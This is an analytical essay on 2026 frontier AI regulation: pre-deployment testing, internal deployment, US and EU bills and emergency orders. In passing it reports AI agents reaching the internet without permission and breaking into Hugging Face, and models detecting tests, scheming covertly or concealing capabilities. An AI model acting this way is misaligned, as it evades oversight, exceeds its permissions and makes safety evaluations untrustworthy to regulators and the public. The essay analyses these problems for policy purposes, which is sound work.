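Employees are among the few people who can compare what a developer says with what it does. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and saying that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

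David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported wider unease among staff at both companies, and Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold models back.

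Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because outsiders rely on reports like the ones he oversaw. Still, a resignation expresses one person's judgement, and colleagues with the same information stayed. Each employee can also warn a company this way only once. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs. If many followed his advice, the companies would have fewer people inside to object to a dangerous release or tell the public about it.

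### What outsiders can learn from this

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue when its tests go badly. The Medicare and Philadelphia incidents are good evidence that even careful developers can leave people uninformed for months, and in those incidents the affected governments themselves complained. Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often developers act in either way. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because the Wall Street Journal got the story and OpenAI confirmed it. If a company had overruled its safety staff and released a model that caused no visible trouble, the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

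The number of published incidents is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI's 19 cases could mean that its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents, or that OpenAI looks harder and publishes more of what it finds. A developer that barely monitors its models could honestly report no incidents.

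## Why impose duties before deployment instead of punishing harm afterwards?

A law that punishes harm can deter it, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent one. This can work even when the harm is permanent. The law deals with murder, for example, mainly by punishing murderers afterwards. Advocates of pre-deployment duties therefore have to explain why the threat of punishment isn't enough for frontier models.

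### The case for acting in advance

The argument took roughly its present form in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper described three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people misusing a model once it is available, and models spread quickly. Anderljung and colleagues thought the models then on sale did not yet seriously endanger public safety, so their argument rested on a forecast about later models.

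Compensation cannot help someone who has died in an epidemic, even if the developer can pay any sum, so this problem is separate from bankruptcy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the belief that a country gains security by giving up AI safety rules, concludes that irreversibility "makes predeployment governance essential." Irreversibility alone does not establish this, because the threat of punishment might still prevent the harm. But the threat will not deter people who do not believe in the danger.

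Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use an economic model to show why duties should come before deployment. In the model, a developer can release a product to everyone or try it on a limited group first. Let *u* be the benefit to each user, *i* the expected harm to that user, *e* the expected harm each user causes to every other person, *N* the number of people, and *c* the developer's own exposure to the harm. Society should allow immediate release when *u − i* is at least *(N + c)e*. An unregulated developer requires only that *u − i* be at least *c* times its own estimate of *e*, which may be too low.

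Charging a developer for the full damage after it occurs would correct its decision if everyone agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects a smaller bill than society does, and one that is certain its product is harmless will ignore the charge. Taxing the expected damage in advance does not solve the problem either, because the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. In the model, the regulator does best by requiring a limited trial when the danger is uncertain enough, then approving or withdrawing the product based on the results.

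The model uses society's estimate of the danger to evaluate every outcome, so it cannot show what happens when a regulator overestimates the danger. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which suits fraud better than an epidemic that a single user could start.

Published weights are a clearer case for acting early, because the developer cannot recall them. In February 2023 Meta announced its language model LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites. Running a trained model costs far less than training it, so a leak or a publication gives the model to many people who could never have built it. A developer that keeps its weights secret can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. This reason therefore applies fully only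 to open-weight models and stolen models.

If a release is irreversible, a small public trial doesn't help. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should then allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the others. The regulator's evidence has to come from tests before the release.

Harm may also spread faster than officials can respond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sorts risks by urgency and by how large and lasting the consequences could be. Urgency depends partly on how fast the harm spreads and how much time there is to intervene. For risks that are high on both measures, the paper recommends assessment before deployment and preparation to intervene afterwards. For others, it recommends monitoring or routine management. This is more careful than requiring advance approval for every model, but someone must still decide which models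 pose the most serious risks.

Finally, every use of a model starts with its developer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British governments long asked existing regulators to supervise AI where people used it, so that a bank's regulator would deal with the bank's AI. This is sensible for banks, but a terrorist has no regulator, and a developer cannot know in advance which of its millions of users is a terrorist. A precaution that the developer builds into the model reaches all of them. The paper accordingly proposes a regulator for the most advanced AI development, alongside rules on use.

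The developer has less control once other people start changing the model. Customers can train it further on their own data or connect it to new tools, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try to remove its safeguards. A check on the developer can account for some of these changes, but not all of them.

### How an assessment works

Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual stages of risk management: set the criteria, identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how bad it would be, compare the result with the criteria, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable. For a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon, an assessment could go like this:

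1. Before testing, the developer writes down which abilities would be dangerous enough to require extra protection. One might be guiding a person with basic training through the production of a known virus.
2. Testers try to find out whether the model has that ability. They switch off its refusals and give it good tools, because an attacker may manage to do the same.
3. If the ability is there, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions, and outside experts try to get past them. Others test whether thieves could reach the weights.
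4. The developer estimates the risk that remains and compares it with the limit it set at the start.
5. It releases the model, restricts it or holds it back. A restriction might mean stronger safeguards, fewer customers or a decision not to publish the weights.

Developers already do much of this voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that they share capability thresholds, protection for weights and restrictions on deployment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around capability levels. Companies use such levels partly because a model's score on a virology test is much easier to measure than the chance that its release leads to an epidemic.

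That makes the fourth step the weakest. The EU's code of practice, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires safety measures throughout a model's life to ensure that systemic risks "are acceptable". The companies that sign the code decide for themselves what is acceptable. Two developers could get the same results from the same tests and reach opposite decisions, and both could say they had followed their procedures.

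The quality of the second and third steps depends on what testers can see. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes counting one hour of testing with full access to a model's internals as five hours with ordinary customer access. The ratio is a placeholder, but a company that reports 10,000 hours of testing reveals little unless it also reports how much access the testers had.

Mehta's larger complaint is that people have put much more work into discovering risks than into making sure somebody acts on them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a dissatisfied regulator could require the developer to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further, and could refuse permission to deploy it in the meantime.

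### When is a test worth its cost?

Suppose, for illustration, that a required test delays a model at a cost of $500 million, mostly because people get its benefits later. Suppose also that the model has some chance *p* of causing $1 trillion in losses, and that the test would avert 30% of such cases. If a life is valued at $10 million, fairly close to the figures American agencies use, $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

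On average the test saves 0.3 × *p* × $1 trillion, or *p* × $300 billion. This exceeds the test's $500 million cost when *p* is above about 0.17%, or one in 600.

The test may also raise a false alarm and hold back a safe model. A 5% chance of a false alarm that costs $2 billion adds $100 million to the expected cost, bringing the total to $600 million. *p* then has to exceed 0.2%.

| Share of disasters the test averts | Break-even chance of disaster, counting delay only | Break-even chance, counting false alarms too |
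|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.17% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1% | 1.2% |

The quality of the test matters much more here than the false alarms do. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% should want only the better test, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject both unless they become cheaper. The 30% also has to be an improvement on what the developer would have done anyway. If the developer already runs a similar test, requiring it by law might avert very little.

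Whether the better test is worth its cost depends just as much on the size of the disaster. Most of the American bills set their threshold at $1 billion of damage. For an accident of that size, the better test would save only $300 million even if the accident were certain, which is less than the delay would cost. A test this expensive makes sense only for harms far above the threshold, so a law that requires tests at the threshold needs much cheaper ones.

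### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Legislators have often required dangerous products to pass an inspection before they are sold. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system for frontier AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. A drug company submits its trial plans and results to the agency before and during testing, and cannot sell the drug until the agency agrees. *Certified Safe* argues that AI's harms, like those of drugs, are so hard to foresee that liability is unlikely to make developers take full account of them.

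But an approved pill's chemistry stays the same for years, while a developer can retrain a model in weeks. A drug also harms mainly the people who take it, so a trial on 3,000 patients reveals many of its dangers, whereas testing an AI model on 3,000 honest users would reveal very little about what it could do for a terrorist.

Aviation regulators deal better with change, because a manufacturer needs further approval to make significant alterations to a certified design. They can also correct their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, although one faulty sensor could make its flight-control software push the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019. The grounding worked because regulators could reach every aircraft, but nobody can reach every copy of a model whose weights are on thousands of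 private computers.

A law could copy the rule on aircraft alterations and require new tests whenever a model changes enough. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recommends this when developers give an AI agent more autonomy, new tools or a different working environment. Deciding how much change is enough is harder for AI, because a small amount of extra training can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody thought to test, whereas an aircraft engineer can usually say which parts of a plane a new wing affects.

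Nuclear regulation relies less on a single approval. The operator must make a structured argument, called a safety case, that the plant is acceptably safe, and American inspectors then work at the site with live access to monitoring data. Such supervision suits a product that keeps changing. However, nuclear inspectors know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous, and AI inspectors would have no comparable measure. A thief could also copy a model's weights to another country, while a reactor stays where it was built.

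*Who Can Say No?* (2026) qualifies all such comparisons by arguing that regulators developed their methods for slower technologies, inside one country's borders, and for risks that they could describe beforehand and mostly reverse. They also never had to inspect something that "can read the check and plan around it," since a reactor, for example, runs the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

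### When deployment is already too late

A duty that starts at release does not cover what a developer does before then, so it would not have applied to the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which was an internal prototype.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why a developer's own use of a model can be riskier than a customer's. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. These models may also have permission to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which no customer's chatbot can do. Yet internal use is among the least regulated uses of AI, according to Mehta.

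It is also hard to say when internal deployment begins. Engineers may try a model on one small task, find it useful and gradually come to rely on it for everything. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, although no single change seemed important enough to report. California and New York require developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

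Officials may not know that a model exists if the company uses it only internally. Once a product is public, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors look for faults. Internal models get none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper point out that a power to demand documents is little help to a regulator that does not know which documents to request or from which company.

Lawyers disagree about how far the European rules cover a company's internal use of AI models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question. Kwon and Casper think the rules would cover most internal use, because a company that builds a model into its own working systems has put it into service.

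Some proposals therefore impose duties from the training stage. Anderljung and colleagues suggested assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in ability from one model to the next. Belfield sets out a gradual version in which developers would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a safety case for it, and perhaps eventually need permission, as is required for a rocket launch or some high-risk biological experiments.

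Security is the best reason to impose duties before deployment. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so a developer has to protect its computers before training finishes. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs. An inspector can check locks, passwords and access lists without knowing what the model will be able to do.

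Judging the model itself is much harder, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Belfield acknowledges that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment. A rule that forbids training based on a forecast would stop some harmless models and prevent the tests that might have shown they were harmless. Requiring tests at intervals during training avoids part of this problem, since the developer can stop when a dangerous ability appears.

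Rules on internal use can also interfere with research. A scientist studying how a model deceives people, for example, may need a version without safeguards. To avoid relying on a single permission decision, Mehta proposes tightening precautions in steps. As a model becomes more capable, more autonomous or more widely connected, the developer would have to isolate it further, limit its tools and pay for more independent checks. The scientist could continue the work on a well-isolated computer, while a company that wanted the same model to manage its data centres would face much stricter conditions.

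### What tests miss

Many developers say they learn most from real use. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei as saying that some of a model's abilities become apparent only after a million people have it. Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which Sam Altman went further, saying that the only appropriate way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn."

Tests before deployment can miss flaws and abilities that users later discover. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Users also found that many models solve harder problems when asked to reason step by step, so a test without that instruction would have underestimated them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites such surprises to argue that even sophisticated checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge in use, and that lawmakers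 should pay more attention to remedies afterwards.

Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. With 100 million conversations a day, the model would do it about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on situations where they expect trouble, but only if they guess correctly.

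These are good reasons to keep watching a model after release, but weaker reasons to skip the earlier test, because a test that averts 30% of disasters can still be worth having. A developer can also learn from use without giving a model to everyone at once. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, as the kind of limited trial that their theory recommends. However, even a small trial can be open to unauthorised access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos on its first day through a contractor's access.

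### Models that recognise a test

More worryingly, a model might behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose contributors include staff of the British government's AI institute, notes that this could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real.

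The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) put language models in control of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some tasks might both look more artificial and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

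Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being evaluated are better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment where adding remarks about being evaluated to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers. In another experiment, researchers altered the awareness itself, and the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied between models.

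Training can make test results harder to interpret. OpenAI found that training its models not to scheme reduced their covert misbehaviour but also made them more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Researchers have responded by making tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic, but in simulated deployments the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a new model, mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as it did with real users. The exception was a set of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, where some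 suspicion is probably useful.

This is progress on everyday behaviour, but it helps less with catastrophic risks, because ordinary traffic contains very few serious attempts to build a weapon, and a test full of such attempts is easy to recognise as a test. Most of these measurements also count only cases where the model's output mentions a possible test, so they would miss a model that recognised the test without mentioning it.

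### Delay and false confidence

Delaying a model's release can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If a model would help researchers find a treatment three months sooner, a three-month test harms the patients who needed the treatment in that time. These patients are hard to identify, and they will not appear in any report on AI accidents. The calculation above includes such losses in the $500 million, but that figure could be far too low for a very useful model.

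Advocates of duties before deployment can answer objections about delay by limiting who has to wait. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator requires no trial when uncertainty about harm is low enough. *Certified Safe* suggests tightening rules after harms or near misses, which would let a regulator start with quick tests, but this works only if the near misses come before the catastrophe.

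Approval may also make people careless. *The Evaluation Differential* warns that regulators, buyers and the public rely on safety claims that may hold only in the test. Suppose that after a model passes, its developer drops other precautions and customers stop watching it closely. For the test that averts 30% of disasters, this carelessness would have to raise the underlying risk by 43% to cancel the benefit. For the test that averts 5%, a rise of just over 5% would be enough, so a weak test that everyone trusts could easily be worse than no test.

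A regulator can reduce this danger by publishing exactly what a test covered, giving approvals an expiry date and leaving developers liable for accidents even after they pass. It also has to be willing to say no. Bank supervisors have often had the power to stop a reckless bank and failed to use it. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that the supervisor of an AI laboratory should record its decisions not to act, as well as its interventions, and have someone review them.

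## How much power over developers do the laws and bills give the public?

No American statute written for frontier models yet gives a supervisor the power to block a model's release. The state laws mostly require developers to explain their practices. European law provides stronger powers, as do the White House's less formal arrangements with the companies. Several bills before Congress would also provide them.

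Under most of the laws and bills, a developer can release a dangerous model if officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so the developer has to hold the model back until officials act.

| Measure, weakest first | What stands in the way of a risky release | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | The developer must publish its safety plan and risk assessments | Models could do mass harm, and developers owe the public an explanation |
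| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same, plus an outside auditor | Developers' own accounts are not reliable enough |
| EU rules | The developer must reduce the risk, and officials can intervene | Promises, competition and lawsuits leave developers too careless |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed evaluator watches the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary can halt a model | Some harms are irreversible, so the government must be able to act before a court does |
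| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model must meet government standards, and the Secretary can block it | Public officials should decide how much risk is acceptable |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must wait for approval | Releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent prohibition | No precaution would make such a system safe enough |

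Supporting a measure near the bottom usually requires most of the beliefs above it too. But someone who thinks a company has no right to set the public's level of risk, for example, could want government standards even if every developer were careful.

### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (CalMatters, 2025). These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights. Smaller companies that meet only the computing threshold publish a shorter report. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer has to explain "whether and how" it manages the risks, so in principle a company could comply by describing a poor plan.

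Once a company has published its plan, however, the law requires the company to follow it. This makes detailed promises legally riskier than vague ones, so a law meant to improve safety gives companies a reason to be vague.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

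The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether these laws would have required a report.

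The July 2026 U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if it does no harm. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if this incident qualified, officials would have heard about the problem under the bill more than a month before the attack.

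### The first year of SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has the longest record of the three. It was partly meant to address what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, calls an evidence dilemma: rules written too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave society exposed. Under the law, developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials use that evidence to write better rules later.

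So far the public has seen only part of this evidence. The safety frameworks are public, but CalMatters reports that nobody can get the incident reports through a public records request. Those reports go to legislators and the governor, sometimes with redactions. California will start publishing anonymized yearly summaries in 2027, so as of December 2026 there is no official public count of incidents under the law.

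Verification is the weakest part. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Few enforcement cases could mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody has caught them breaking it. Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, said that it "does a little, not enough."

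The Carnegie report is more favourable and describes officials as having the power to verify what companies tell them. But it says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which is close to ARI's complaint. ARI wants stronger federal rules, so it has a reason to stress the gaps, while one of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

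*Trust but Verify* lists some important choices that are still open: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. A two-page framework and an eighty-page one might both satisfy a loose reading of the law, but an outside expert would learn much only from the longer one.

AEI defends this kind of law by arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to start with disclosure but a weaker reason to require nothing more, since an inspector can check whether a company is keeping its promises without detailed technical rules.

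### From audits to licensed evaluators

Illinois went a step further with the compulsory outside audits in SB 315, which AEI counted among the enacted state laws by October 2026.

An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises, or judge whether the promises were good enough to begin with. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require both from the largest developers. It sorts companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

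| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; send officials regular summaries of risks from internal use |
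| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the precautions are adequate |

The Department of Commerce would license the evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain which tests it planned to use. After that, the process would run as follows:

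1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends its findings to Commerce and the developer simultaneously.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about any recommended changes.
3. The evaluator has another seven days to judge whether that response is good enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the findings, the developer sends Commerce its own report, including the evaluator's opinion, and publishes the findings with any permitted redactions.

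The bill lets evaluators see unredacted records and question staff, and it covers models that the developer uses only internally. But it sets no fine for rejecting an evaluator's advice, though later regulations might require some corrections. A developer could disagree, explain why and carry on, unless the danger were serious enough for an emergency order.

The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the earlier example, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, could pass if it were likely to save many more than a thousand lives. An outsider would now check the company's reasoning, but the bill does not explain how to count benefits, so an optimistic enough forecast of medical breakthroughs could outweigh almost any risk.

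Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. The licence is meant to counteract this, because an evaluator would lose it if a model it had verified failed the test, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Andrew Freedman, the head of a group called Fathom, welcomed the idea in comments collected by Capitol Releases, predicting a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes." But the bill also protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If the first sign of a bad evaluation is a disaster, revoking the licence comes too late. Advocates make the same objection to relying on lawsuits against developers.

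The computing threshold could also become a problem, because Commerce could raise it but not lower it. If better methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

### How an emergency order would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, including against smaller developers that have no licensed evaluator.

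Suppose an evaluator reaches that conclusion on 1 March:

- **4 March:** The deadline for the referral.
- **5 March:** The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.
- **15 March:** The last day for the developer to request a hearing.
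- **14 April:** If the developer waited until the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by now. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but can also choose the hearing officer.
- **16 April:** The Secretary issues a final order with written reasons. Without one, the provisional order would expire on 19 April, after 45 days.
- **15 July:** The final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it.

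The developer could not normally challenge the order in court until 16 April, six weeks after it took effect. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the developer might never get a court to review it, except on constitutional grounds. This part of the bill relies most heavily on the claim that some harms are irreversible. A wrongful six-week suspension costs money and delays any benefits from the model, but the developer can resume afterwards.

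The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful or arbitrary, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

"Imminent" is also a looser condition than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe itself is not close, though a court might require something more urgent.

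A developer that disobeyed an order could be fined $10 million per violation per day. A company that had only just reached the top tier might have revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so it could not afford to keep paying such a fine. A much richer developer might be able to, which helps explain why wilful violations could also lead to ten years in prison. The maximum fine for breaching most of the other duties is $1 million per violation per day.

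These details come from the July text. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. She said the full text would follow, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on independent evaluators and lets the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

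Trahan may have lost some Republican support by revising the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July bill. Obernolte, who led that bill with her, had not formally joined the new version by early December, although Trahan said they were still talking.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft also requires outside evaluators, but that they need no licence and can certify themselves. The Commerce Department could not set standards for the evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

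Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

If the evidence of danger were strong but not conclusive, the July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model at once, and a judge would later uphold the final order if it was lawful and reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use until the government had convinced a judge, who might reasonably decide that the evidence was too weak.

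Critics objected to both parts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft directs judges to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

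Going to a judge first has some merit. Anthropic says the government gave no specific reasons for its June order against the company's models, and a court would have demanded some. Hashim harshly criticizes the draft but accepts that it came from a company that a capricious administration had targeted. He also prefers its provisions on company security, failed containment and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

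The government can follow a fair process without waiting for a court in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first, then requires reasons, a hearing and an expiry date. What happened in June also does not justify letting an evaluator certify itself.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

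### Standards, approval and prohibition

The European rules give officials more power than any American law in force, though they do not require approval before release either. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still decide which risks are acceptable, so the effect of the rules depends largely on how often the Commission is willing to overrule them.

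Senate negotiators were considering similar powers in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), and override state AI laws.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills of December. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

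The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models improve or how quickly the developer increases the resources that go into them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, and so in effect forbid fully automated AI research. None of the other measures short of a ban covers the pace of development. A supporter has to believe both that a particular model might be dangerous and that models can improve too fast for anyone to check.

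The bill's main drawback is delay. The Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other provisions would begin 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of the new duties would start in July 2028.

The MONITOR Act has a simpler rule that developers could not release a model without the government's approval, although independent organisations would do the evaluation. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued that social media showed what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. This argument about weak incentives justifies supervision, but the case for making every developer wait for approval also depends on some releases being irreversible.

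Whether MONITOR or SAFE gives the public more power depends on the danger. MONITOR is stricter about release, because a model stays off the market if officials don't act. SAFE has government staff do the testing and covers more of what companies do before release, so it would be more useful against an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

Both ideas have been proposed before. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023. In 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before models reached the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

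The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit the most advanced systems, regardless of test results. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The department would have to make technical judgements about whether a new model could do what the law forbids. A ban therefore needs much the same tests as an approval system, and faces the same difficulty if a model conceals what it can do.

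### Should federal law replace state law?

For most of 2026, the main federal proposals would have replaced parts of the state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers involving outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and enforced general laws. The act's override had no expiry date, unlike the three-year override in the June draft.

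A national framework would be simpler because developers would not have to prepare different audits for different states, and officials would not have to collect the same reports several times. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, presented the bill as a national framework based on risk.

For the largest developers, the July bill was also stricter than SB 53 in most respects, so the main loss would have been the states' freedom to pass stricter laws. That freedom matters if Congress seldom updates the federal law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI audits, told Hashim that a bill overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time." The FRONTIER Act did better by that standard than Anthropic's draft, because it let officials write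 and update the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

Timing was another difficulty. The July bill gave large developers a year to publish a framework under federal law but did not delay its override of state law, so California might have had to stop enforcing its rules on frameworks up to a year before the federal ones applied.

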